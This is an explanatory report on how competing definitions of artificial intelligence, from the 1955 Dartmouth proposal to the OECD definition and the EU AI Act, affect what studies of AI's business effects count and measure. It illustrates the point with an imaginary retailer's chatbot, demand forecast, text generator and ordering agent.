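# Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology: how definitions of AI shape what studies of its business effects measure

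## The systems called AI and the effects that studies look for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a name for computer systems that perform tasks people associate with human intelligence, such as answering questions, recognising images or forecasting. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the field its name in 1955, and people have since applied it to programs that have little in common technically. Many economists now treat AI as a single general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity. Research on its business effects covers how many and what kinds of firms use AI, and how their sales, staffing and prices change.

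Companies use the term AI just as broadly. On earnings calls for the second quarter of 2026, retailers applied it to customer experience, supply chains and personalised shopping, as Gross reported in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (2026). For example, an imaginary retailer sells clothes and household goods online and in forty shops. It runs four systems that vendors could all sell as AI: a scripted chatbot for returns, a demand forecast, a language model that writes product texts, and an agent that orders goods from suppliers.

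### Four systems in one retailer

The returns chatbot is a rule-based system, a program that follows rules people have written. A customer enters an order number and the program looks up the purchase date. If the purchase is less than thirty days old and the item is not underwear, the program issues a returns label. Otherwise, it passes the customer to a member of staff. The retailer needs a clear returns policy, a link to its order records and somebody to edit the rules when the policy changes, but it doesn't need historical data or machine-learning specialists. Some researchers would not count the chatbot as AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), a study of Danish firms, uses a definition that stresses data-driven learning and algorithmic decision-making over rule-based automation.

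The demand forecast comes from machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Machine learning that forecasts, classifies or scores is called predictive AI. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) describe gradient-boosted trees as the proven method in retail. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Their version used past sales of each item, rolling averages, the current price relative to the item's highest recent price, the calendar and the promotion plan.

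A demand forecast affects a business only when someone acts on it. In a simulation of store orders, Iyer and Dabbeeru set a cost of 1 for each unit left over and r/(1 − r) for each unit short, where r is the target probability that the order covers demand. At r = 0.8, each missing unit costs 4, and the store orders the quantity that the forecast gives an 80% chance of being enough. A better forecast then means less unsold stock and fewer empty shelves. Retailers also use demand forecasts to plan promotions, review product categories and agree terms with suppliers.

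This system needs the retailer's own sales history above all. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues found in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2018) that Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as its sales record lengthened, though by less and less, while adding more products to a category did little. Iyer and Dabbeeru found a related weakness in their trees, whose forecasts for items kept out of training came to only about two thirds of actual sales on some data sets. Specialists matter too. More than ten Zalando employees wrote *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), which describes the online fashion company's own forecasting model. They had to deal with a constantly changing catalogue and a close link between price and demand.

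That need for specialists may be weakening. Developers now pretrain forecasting models on large collections of data series, and a firm can apply such a model to its own sales without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cites a benchmark on which three pretrained models each had lower error than every statistical and neural baseline. The retailer would still need a usable sales history for each product.

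The product texts come from generative AI, machine-learning models that produce text, images, code or other content. A large language model is a generative model trained on vast amounts of text. An employee enters the material, size and colour of a coat, and the model returns a description. According to *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025), using an existing model is the simplest way to start and requires no special training. For product texts, a subscription and someone to check the results may be enough.

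The firm must do more before the same model can answer customers' questions about returns, because a general model does not contain this retailer's policy. Meincke and Terwiesch describe a common remedy, retrieval-augmented generation. The firm splits its policy documents into short pieces and stores them in a database. When a customer asks a question, the software finds the most relevant pieces and gives them to the model along with the question. The retailer could therefore have a rule-based returns chatbot and a generative one that look much the same on a customer's screen.

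An AI agent is a generative model set up to carry out a multi-step task with tools and little supervision. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulated vending-machine business for testing agents, the agent searches for popular products, finds wholesalers near its address and emails them to ask what they stock. It then sends an order with product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number, and the goods arrive a few days later.

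In a real supermarket the agent also needs access to the company's systems. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built with a large supermarket chain, in which six agents divide the work, from forecasting and stock monitoring to purchase orders, supplier confirmation and deliveries to shops. The agents connect to the tills, the stock database and the suppliers' systems, and a manager must approve an order before it becomes final. The developers also adapted the language models to retail data such as sales records and past orders, so the project involved much more than buying a subscription. The prototype also makes the kinds of AI harder to separate, since its demand forecasts come from a language model.

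An agent's mistakes can cost money directly. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of the company's Claude model ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The episode illustrates why a retailer might want a person to approve orders, but it is poor evidence about current agents because the models of mid-2025 were much weaker than today's.

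### Why their effects may differ

Different firms tend to adopt AI systems with different requirements. Pulito and colleagues separate "core AI" (machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition) from generative AI. They argue that core AI typically requires investment in data systems, technical expertise and reorganisation, whereas generative AI is often a cheap, publicly available tool. About 31% of the Danish firms used core AI and about 50% used generative AI, which the researchers asked about only in 2024. Firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to use core AI, and firms with many graduates of other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. A comparison of users with non-users may therefore reflect differences between the firms as well as any effect of the software.

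The timing of effects may also differ between AI systems. The University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* summarises research on 15 years of AI-skilled employment at US public companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with roughly one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year from 2018 to 2024. The gains built up over several years, and the researchers attribute them to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge in a company's systems, data and ways of working. A retailer with its own forecasting team could plausibly see gains build up in this way, but it is much less clear that a retailer with a subscription to a text-writing tool would. Staffing data are also a poor guide to how much the subscribing retailer uses AI.

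The effect also depends on what the firm had before it adopted AI. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A generative chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% relative to a comparison group that got only an automatic message that no customer service was available. In further tests, the chatbot performed about as well as human staff. Customers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than customers who dealt only with humans, though the statistical support for this difference was weaker (p < 0.1). Sales rose by 2.1% when the retailer placed AI-written product descriptions above the human-written ones, which were often thin or missing.

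In the search experiment at the same company, generative AI rewrote customers' search queries, and sales rose by 2.9%. The comparison group used the retailer's ordinary search engine, which already ran on machine learning. The 2.9% is therefore the effect of adding generative AI to predictive AI, rather than the effect of using AI instead of no AI.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* gives three criteria for a general-purpose technology: many sectors use it, it has inherent potential for improvement, and its progress makes research and development in those sectors more productive. Electricity is a standard example, because it spread through most industries, improved as it spread, and made new machines and factory layouts worth inventing. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General purpose technologies* (2005) dates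 US electrification from 1894 to 1930 and finds that productivity growth slowed at the start of that period.

Economists often shorten "general-purpose technology" to "GPT". GPT is also the name of OpenAI's family of language models, where it stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", so a phrase such as "GPT adoption" could mean either. Writing the economic term in full avoids the confusion.

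Researchers can use evidence from patents and job advertisements to test whether AI meets the three criteria. Whether or not it does, calling it a general-purpose technology affects measurement, because someone who thinks of AI as one technology, like electricity, has a reason to put the returns chatbot and the ordering agent in one category and look for one effect.

### The outcomes that studies measure

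Researchers look for that effect in sales, employment and output per worker. Sales are the easiest to observe in an experiment. Employment is the number of people who work for a firm, or sometimes the number in a given occupation. Output per worker, also called labour productivity, is what a firm produces divided by its number of staff. Employment and output per worker can move in opposite directions. If the retailer has 100 employees and its chatbot lets it produce the same output with 95, employment falls by 5%, output per worker rises by about 5.3%, and sales do not change.

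Prices show whether a firm passes a cost saving on to its customers or keeps it as profit. Value to consumers is harder to measure. Economists usually define it as consumer surplus, the most a customer would have paid minus the actual price. Higher sales do not show that customers are better off, since persuasive text can lead people to buy things they later regret. Fang and colleagues raised this problem and examined product returns and customer ratings as a partial check. Neither got worse, and the return rate fell by 3.9% in the product-description experiment. They call this evidence "useful but imperfect", which seems right, because some dissatisfied customers never send a product back.

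### Inventing AI, using it and being exposed to it

A firm can invent AI, use it, or be exposed to it. A software company that develops a new forecasting method is inventing AI, and it may hold patents on the method. A retailer that buys the software is using AI, which researchers call adoption. An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that researchers count as users under a stated definition. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it. The retailer's copywriters, for example, were highly exposed to language models before the retailer bought one. Exposure scores are an uncertain guide to actual use, since Pulito and colleagues found that the common ones differ substantially in how well they predict which firms adopt AI.

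In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review with the same title as the Maryland summary, Babina (2026) argues that differences between datasets can lead researchers to different conclusions. Datasets differ in whether they record the invention of AI or its use, and in whether they record work done inside the firm or outsourced work. Some reflect only what investors believe about a company.

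Direct records of AI use are scarce, so researchers often rely on a proxy, something observable that stands in for it. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, for example, measure a firm's investment in AI by its AI-skilled staff. This proxy would count the imaginary retailer's forecasting team but probably miss its subscription for product texts. It may also work better for large firms. Among Danish firms that use core AI, over half of those with more than 100 employees had developed it internally, compared with roughly 30 to 37% of smaller ones, though "internally" can include building on another company's platform.

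Asking firms directly also has problems. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that the measured adoption rate depends on how a survey asks the question. Respondents may also not know the answer. In the Danish surveys, 23% of firms were unsure whether they used core AI, and Pulito and colleagues counted them as non-users. Some of those firms probably did use it and were therefore misclassified.

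What a study counts as AI matters when results seem to conflict. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, found that around 70% of firms used AI and over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity. The firms and the questions differed, and the software may have differed too. A retailer with only a text-writing subscription and a retailer with ten years of machine-learned forecasts could both truthfully answer that they use AI, so readers need to know which systems a study counted to interpret the effect it reports.

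## How researchers have defined AI since 1955

### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" came into use through a funding proposal in August 1955. John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that about ten people could spend two months at Dartmouth the next summer. According to Wikipedia's article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy chose a new name partly because he did not want to accept Norbert Wiener, the founder of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, as a guru or have to argue with him.

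*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the study on the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. For example, if someone could write down exactly how a person forms a concept, a programmer could make a computer do the same. The proposal left open what form such a description would take.

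In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth. They listed seven problems: writing programs that take full advantage of existing computers, programming a computer to use a language, arranging "neuron nets" so that they form concepts, measuring the complexity of calculations, building machines that improve themselves, classifying kinds of abstraction, and finding out whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some controlled randomness. On language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Neuron nets, which were sets of hypothetical neurons, were the ancestors of the neural networks in today's language models. So the first description of the field covered both hand-written rules and networks that learn.

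The four also planned to work in different ways. Minsky described a machine that people could train by trial and error. McCarthy doubted that trial and error would get far if it only linked sensory data to movements. He wanted to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. Rochester saw two reasonable approaches. Researchers could find out how the brain produces original ideas and copy it, or they could pick a class of problems and write a program that solves them. He thought either would probably work eventually, but could not tell which would be quicker.

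The best-known definition from Dartmouth is in a mailing list at the back of the typescript. It defines the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list includes people who had taken part in the summer project or visited it, so it must be later than the 1955 proposal.

### A goal without a method

Half a century later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined AI for a general audience as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", especially intelligent computer programs. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He wrote that there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence. He added that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence, but could not say in general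 which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

In both 1955 and 2007, McCarthy described a goal for AI without specifying a method. Hand-written rules, statistics and neural networks all qualify if they help a machine act intelligently, and McCarthy added that the methods need not resemble anything in biology. The 2007 text lists a dozen branches of AI, including logic, search, planning and genetic programming. Learning from experience is only one of these branches, and its description has a single sentence on neural networks.

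McCarthy also rejected the idea that a machine is either intelligent or not. He would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively on a task that needs only well-understood mechanisms. This view of intelligence is reasonable, but it makes AI users harder to count, since a survey usually needs a yes-or-no answer.

### From symbolic programs to agents

In its first decades, AI mostly meant symbolic programs, which represent facts as statements and use rules to draw conclusions from them. In the approach McCarthy called logical AI, a program represents its general knowledge, the facts of the situation and its goals as sentences in a logical language, then infers which actions would achieve the goals. Few of these symbolic programs had customers. Schank (1991) recalls in *Where's the AI?* that before the early 1980s almost all AI programs were doctoral theses that worked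 on a few examples. The language program SHRDLU, for instance, handled 31 examples.

AI became a commercial product in the 1980s in the form of expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules. The best-documented business case is XCON, which checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from many components, and some orders contained incompatible parts or lacked an essential one. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, describes how staff called technical editors had to correct the orders and write assembly instructions. The editors had become a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate their work had failed.

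John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON for DEC and delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules. Each rule joined a condition to an action. One rule helped decide whether a particular disk would fit in a cabinet. The program searched for a rule whose condition matched the order so far, carried out the action and added the result to its working memory. It repeated these steps until it had a complete specification.

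Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy. It puts the savings at $25 million a year, as does Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. A course text from the University of Auckland reports that DEC put them at about $40 million, and that the system cost many millions to build. XCON was clearly useful, since DEC came to rely on it for almost all its computer systems, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The second figure is about 60% higher than the first, and neither source explains what DEC compared XCON with or whether it subtracted the cost of upkeep.

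That cost was probably large. Polit thought that maintenance was likely the biggest expense of any expert system, because specialists keep learning and someone has to update the rules. DEC's first maintenance group knew little about AI, did not know the programming language, and needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. By the time of Polit's article, XCON had 2,500 rules, and DEC was training maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. XCON and the imaginary retailer's returns chatbot are both rule-based, yet XCON needed the kind of investment in skills and organisation that the Danish researchers associate with machine learning. A system's technique alone is therefore a poor guide to how much investment it needs.

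Researchers did not always regard statistical methods as AI. Schank recalls a colleague at Yale in 1974 whose program recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by matching each sound to the closest of ten stored prototypes. Schank decided this was not AI, because the method seemed unlikely to work for a whole vocabulary. By 1991 he could imagine a program that used the same method for every English word, and he expected some people to call it AI. Today's surveys routinely count speech recognition as AI, whatever method it uses.

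Machine learning gradually took over tasks that had belonged to expert systems. In 2007 McCarthy described a program that advises whether to accept a credit card purchase as an example of a feasible expert system. Fraud detection is now a standard use of predictive AI. McCarthy also complained of the "scandalous weakness" of programs that played the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that combined neural networks with search, beat one of the world's best players.

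By 2020 some researchers had made learning part of the definition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Definitions*, a one-page guide by the computer scientist Christopher Manning, contrasts earlier work, in which people programmed machines to behave cleverly, with the present emphasis on machines that learn. Manning describes a fully pre-programmed factory robot as flexible and accurate "but not intelligent". By that standard, XCON would presumably not be intelligent either, because it improved only when DEC's staff changed its rules.

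Manning calls deep learning, the use of large neural networks with many layers, the most successful approach to machine learning. One training task in the guide is predicting each successive word in a sentence. Large language models learn mainly from this task, and a model that can predict the next word can also write text, which makes it generative AI. The Dartmouth proposal had listed neuron nets and language as separate problems, but neural networks turned out to be the way to program a computer to use language. The same models became AI agents when developers gave them tools and longer tasks.

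### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's foundational textbook, compared definitions of AI from eight other textbooks published between 1978 and 1993. They sorted them by whether they concern how a system thinks or how it acts, and by whether they measure the system against people or against an ideal of rationality. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) explains the four resulting types and gives a current example of each. Most of the older definitions in the table below come from *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (Rapaport, 2022), and assigning definitions to the four types takes some judgement.

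| Type | What makes a system AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acting humanly | It does what people do, by whatever means | Dartmouth mailing list; Nilsson (1971); Alan Turing Institute |
| Thinking humanly | It processes information in a way modelled on human thought | Boden (1977), in part; Deutsche Telekom |
| Thinking rationally | It reasons correctly, by logic or statistical inference | Google ("computer programming that learns and adapts") |
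| Acting rationally | It achieves its goals well, by whatever means | Russell and Norvig (2003); McCarthy (2007); Nilsson (2010); European Commission |

The Dartmouth conjecture is hard to classify because it concerns features of intelligence such as learning, which suggests a definition based on thinking, but leaves open whether human intelligence is the model. Some researchers have also changed the type of definition they use. In 1971 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wanted machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. By 2010 he defined intelligence, without mentioning people, as the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". McCarthy's 2007 definition is also about achieving goals, whereas the Dartmouth mailing list compares machines with people.

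The choice of type affects which of the retailer's four systems count as AI. The returns chatbot does a clerk's job, so it fits "acting humanly", but it fails Google's definition because it does not learn. The demand forecast uses statistical inference and best fits "thinking rationally". The ordering agent pursues a goal and fits "acting rationally", which is an extremely broad type. Russell and Norvig defined AI as the study of agents that receive information from their environment and act on it, and even a thermostat is an agent in this sense. The term "AI agent" has a much narrower meaning in software brochures.

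Researchers tend to favour the rational types. Krafft and colleagues cite a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who classified 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and placed 987 of them in the rational types. In 2019 Krafft's team surveyed two groups of AI researchers, 98 and 86 people, and compared their views with published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions that emphasise what a system technically does, while policy-makers tended to compare systems with human thought and behaviour.

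Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with humans would draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. That concern was fair in 2020 but is weaker now, because language models write, answer questions and program in ways that people readily compare with human work. In business surveys, such definitions may now cause a different problem, because respondents may think of software that writes product text but overlook software that forecasts demand, which seems less human.

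### The AI effect

A system that everyone once considered AI can stop being called AI, a pattern people now call the AI effect. Krafft and colleagues quote McCarthy's description of it: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Schank's examples are chess programs and optical character readers, which turn printed text into computer text. Both were AI "as long as it was unclear how to make them work", but by 1991 shops sold chess programs as toys and nobody called them AI.

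Under some definitions, what counts as AI changes as researchers solve problems. Around 1971 the computer scientist Bertram Raphael suggested that AI is a collective name for problems that we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. Rapaport notes that, under this definition, a problem stops being part of AI once somebody solves it. In *The Nature of AI*, Bundy objected to a similar definition, that AI means getting a machine to do what only humans have done before, because what it covers shifts with every success.

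Schank gives three reasons for the effect. First, the novelty wears off. Second, people confuse a machine that does something intelligent with a model of human intelligence, and then judge the machine inadequate. Third, most of the work of turning a prototype into a reliable product looks like ordinary software engineering. Schank's company took about thirty person-years to build ATRANS, a program that read banks' international money-transfer messages, and programmers who spent their days on abbreviations of bank names asked where the AI was.

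Some programs have lost the AI label fairly, though. Researchers took up chess hoping to learn how to solve problems in general. The successful programs instead searched enormous numbers of moves, which Schank thought revealed little about intelligence in other areas. McCarthy agreed, and compared competitions between chess programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. On this view, chess programs stopped counting as AI because their method did not generalise, and their success had little to do with it.

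The effect still influences what people report. Krafft and colleagues cite research in which municipal employees did not regard automated licence plate readers as AI, although these devices rely on character recognition, which Schank had seen people stop calling AI. A retailer that has used demand-forecasting software for ten years could easily tell a survey, likewise, that it doesn't use AI.

### When the label sells

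Money can also influence what people call AI. When investors discovered expert systems in the early 1980s, they too asked where the AI was. In Schank's view, it lay in finding out what specialists knew and representing it well. That answer would not have impressed venture capitalists, so sellers pointed instead to the "inference engine", the part of the program that applies the rules. Schank describes these engines as "pretty simple pieces of software" that checked whether the rules led to any conclusion.

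The label helped to create the expert-system shell, a programming environment with an inference engine, to which customers added their own rules. Investors wanted a product that a company could sell 100,000 times, and a custom expert system solved only one customer's problem. Schank argues that little of any complexity was built with these shells, because the hard part was knowing which rules to write. He had founded a competing company and favoured a different technique, so he was not a neutral observer. But his account agrees with DEC's experience, where people who could maintain the rules were scarce.

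According to Schank, business buyers then began to expect an inference engine in anything with AI in it, and other AI researchers had trouble explaining that their work was AI too. The same incentive exists whenever AI is fashionable, and it leads to some of the exaggerated claims that companies make today.

Relabelling raises a count of AI users and the AI effect lowers it, but there is little reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The AI effect mostly leaves out older systems that work well, such as those for forecasting and character recognition, while relabelling mostly adds recent purchases. A survey that lets respondents decide what counts as AI may therefore make adoption look more recent than it is, even if the total is about right.

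### Does AI need a definition?

In a 2016 report, a Stanford study panel judged that the lack of a precise, universally accepted definition of AI "probably has helped the ..." (reproduced in AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)*, 2021). Researchers worked from a rough sense of direction instead. The panel treated intelligence as a spectrum, on which a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. It offered no test of whether vagueness caused the growth, and the field might also have grown with a strict definition.

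Krafft and colleagues credit the panel's sentence to Philip Agre, who trained at MIT's AI laboratory and later became a social scientist. Agre's own view was more mixed. Loose terms such as "planning" let researchers carry an idea from one subject to another, for instance from storytelling programs to design programs. But the same terms could describe almost any behaviour, which Agre thought made it hard for AI researchers to imagine an alternative to their methods. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* makes a related argument that current terms such as "agent" and "hallucination" each have a narrow technical meaning and a human-like everyday one, and that this combination affects how funders, policy-makers and the public understand the systems.

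Vagueness can also make people misunderstand each other. Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, uses an analogy from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which imagines a world where the only word for any means of transport is "vehicle". People argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After an advance in rocketry, customers call their car dealers to ask about faster models. Dahlgren proposes using separate words for different kinds of AI, such as generative and predictive AI.

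In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) argues for a single working definition of AI. Wang says that a definition influences the path of research and sets four criteria for a good one: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system must cope with situations it does not fully understand, with limited time and computing power. A conventional program that follows a predetermined procedure is not intelligent in this sense, however useful it is, so the returns chatbot would not count.

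The published replies criticize Wang's proposed definition on several grounds. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts it as one definition among many but objects to using any narrow definition to dictate what counts as AI. Stone, who led the writing of the AI100 report, prefers a "big tent" in which researchers with different aims work side by side. Stone also finds that Wang's short definition needs more than two pages of explanation before a reader can tell what it covers. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, another reply, suggests giving more weight to success at tasks, which is closer to how people judge animals and human experts.

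Replying to Wang in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objects that Wang defines intelligence but neglects the word "artificial". Rapaport would define AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He also distinguishes forward-looking definitions, which describe what researchers hope to achieve, from backward-looking ones, which describe what they have done. The Dartmouth conjecture is forward-looking, which helps explain why it has survived every change of technique. A list of existing technologies is backward-looking and much easier to apply to a firm, but it needs revising whenever a new kind of system appears, as happened when the Danish surveys added generative AI in 2024.

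Stone's argument is stronger for research. Neural networks were a minor branch in McCarthy's 2007 list, and a field that had settled on a strict definition based on logic could have excluded them. But statisticians need the sharp boundary that Wang asks for when they count AI use. Wang had argued that policy-makers need a definition to judge what AI systems will be able to do. Stone answered that AI "is not one thing", and that governments should make rules for particular technologies, sector by sector. Statisticians could likewise ask firms about forecasting, text generation and agents separately, without first defining intelligence.

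Lawmakers have less freedom to avoid the general term once it is in a law. Krafft and colleagues point out that when a law lacks a clear definition, the officials who carry it out cannot tell which systems it covers. The municipal employees who left out licence plate readers would have faced this problem.

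## Definitions written for laws and official statistics

Regulators and statisticians have to decide whether a particular system counts as AI, which they cannot do with a definition that states only a goal, such as making intelligent machines.

### Researchers and policy documents in 2019

In the late 2010s, many documents that gave advice on AI policy did not define AI. Krafft and colleagues started with AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 83 AI ethics and policy documents and analysed the 40 English-language ones with "artificial intelligence" in the title. Fifteen contained recommendations about AI but no definition of it. Three coders sorted the definitions in the others into Russell and Norvig's four types, and 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Companies and non-governmental organisations wrote some of the documents, so the sample is an imperfect guide to what lawmakers thought.

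The AI researchers in the comparison came mostly from mailing lists. In the first survey, only 18 of the 98 wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were of the rational types, which concern correct reasoning or achieving goals. This result is weak because the two coders at first agreed on only 56% of the definitions. The second survey is better evidence. Its 86 participants chose between four ready-made definitions, one of each type, and 65% chose a rational one, but some may have picked a definition because they liked its wording.

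Researchers agreed more about particular technologies. Without seeing any definition, 93% agreed at least somewhat that the voice assistant Siri relies on AI, 80% said the same about licence plate readers, and none said so about binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them substantially, with 60% calling it AI. Questions about named technologies may therefore get more consistent answers than questions about AI in general, at least from specialists.

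### The OECD definition

Krafft and colleagues wanted a definition that covers present and future systems, that non-experts can understand and that officials can apply. They recommended the definition adopted in May 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They checked that it covered licence plate readers, but did not discuss whether it excluded ordinary software.

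According to the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024), the member countries chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible. They approved a revised wording in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The table compares the two versions and gives the OECD's reasons for the changes.

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
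|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | No change |
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers do not write down every objective a system has |
| No equivalent | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, plays an important role |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Generative AI produces text, images and video |
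| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing while in use |

A programmer can give a forecasting program an explicit objective, such as making its errors as small as possible. ChatGPT's objectives are partly implicit. It learned them from imitating human text and from people's feedback on its answers.

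The most important addition is "infers". In the OECD's sense, a system infers how to generate outputs when it uses one or more models to compute an output from its input. For example, an image-recognition system passes the pixels of a picture through a neural network and returns a label. The term also covers building the model, when developers or their software derive it from data or other input. That input can be rules that people supply, so a system does not have to learn from data to qualify as AI.

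The list of outputs fits the imaginary retailer well, since its demand forecast is a prediction, its product texts are content, and its agent's orders are decisions. The definition's final sentence excludes no systems, because it notes only that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness and sets no minimum for either.

The OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, and expects users of its definition to add criteria for their own purposes. The 2023 wording was still current in August 2025, when the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quoted it in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025).

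### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines an AI system in wording very close to the OECD's 2023 definition. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, saying that an AI system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" show it. Autonomy is required but easy to satisfy, since a system qualifies even if a person types in the input, as long as the system produces the output by itself. Nearly all software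 runs on a machine, serves some objective and influences something. In practice, therefore, inference is the main element that separates AI from other software.

The Commission recognises machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the two groups of techniques that enable inference. In the second group, people encode facts and rules and the system reasons from them. A recital, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the law, excludes systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

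The Commission also excludes some software that uses data. A program that forecasts a shop's daily sales of an item by taking the past average is outside the definition, even though the Commission concedes that such simple predictors may technically count as machine learning. The retailer's gradient-boosted trees would presumably be inside it. Both programs give the manager the same kind of forecast, so the legal difference depends on how sophisticated the method is.

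The Commission suggests that when software speeds up established mathematical methods, many years of use may indicate that the software does only "basic data processing" and is not AI. This comes close to making the AI effect part of official guidance, since a firm's oldest and best-tested systems would be the most likely to stop counting as AI.

The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines four days later and adopted the final version on 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the definition of an AI system. The amendment postponed the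 duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Council of the EU, 2026, recitals).

### Four test cases

Four examples show where these definitions are clear and where they are not. The first is a spreadsheet formula, typed by an employee, that averages the last four weeks' sales of a coat to predict next week's. The second is a fixed if-then rule that issues a returns label if the purchase is less than thirty days old. The third is XCON, a 1980s expert system that checked computer orders. The fourth is a language model that writes product descriptions. Whether each example counts as AI under the two versions of the OECD's definition is partly a matter of interpretation, since neither version lists exclusions.

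| System | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Act with the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Disputed: in on a literal reading | Disputed: probably out | Out |
| Fixed if-then rule | Disputed: in on a literal reading | Disputed | Out |
| Expert system | In | In | In, though the guidelines are inconsistent |
| Language model | In | In | In |

The spreadsheet formula meets the literal 2019 wording because it makes a prediction for an objective that a person has set. The 2023 wording also requires the system to infer how to generate its output, but here the employee worked that out. This is a good but not conclusive reason to exclude the formula, because the OECD accepts models that people develop by hand and says that its definition includes simple systems. The Commission excludes the formula both as a standard spreadsheet and as a forecast based on an average.

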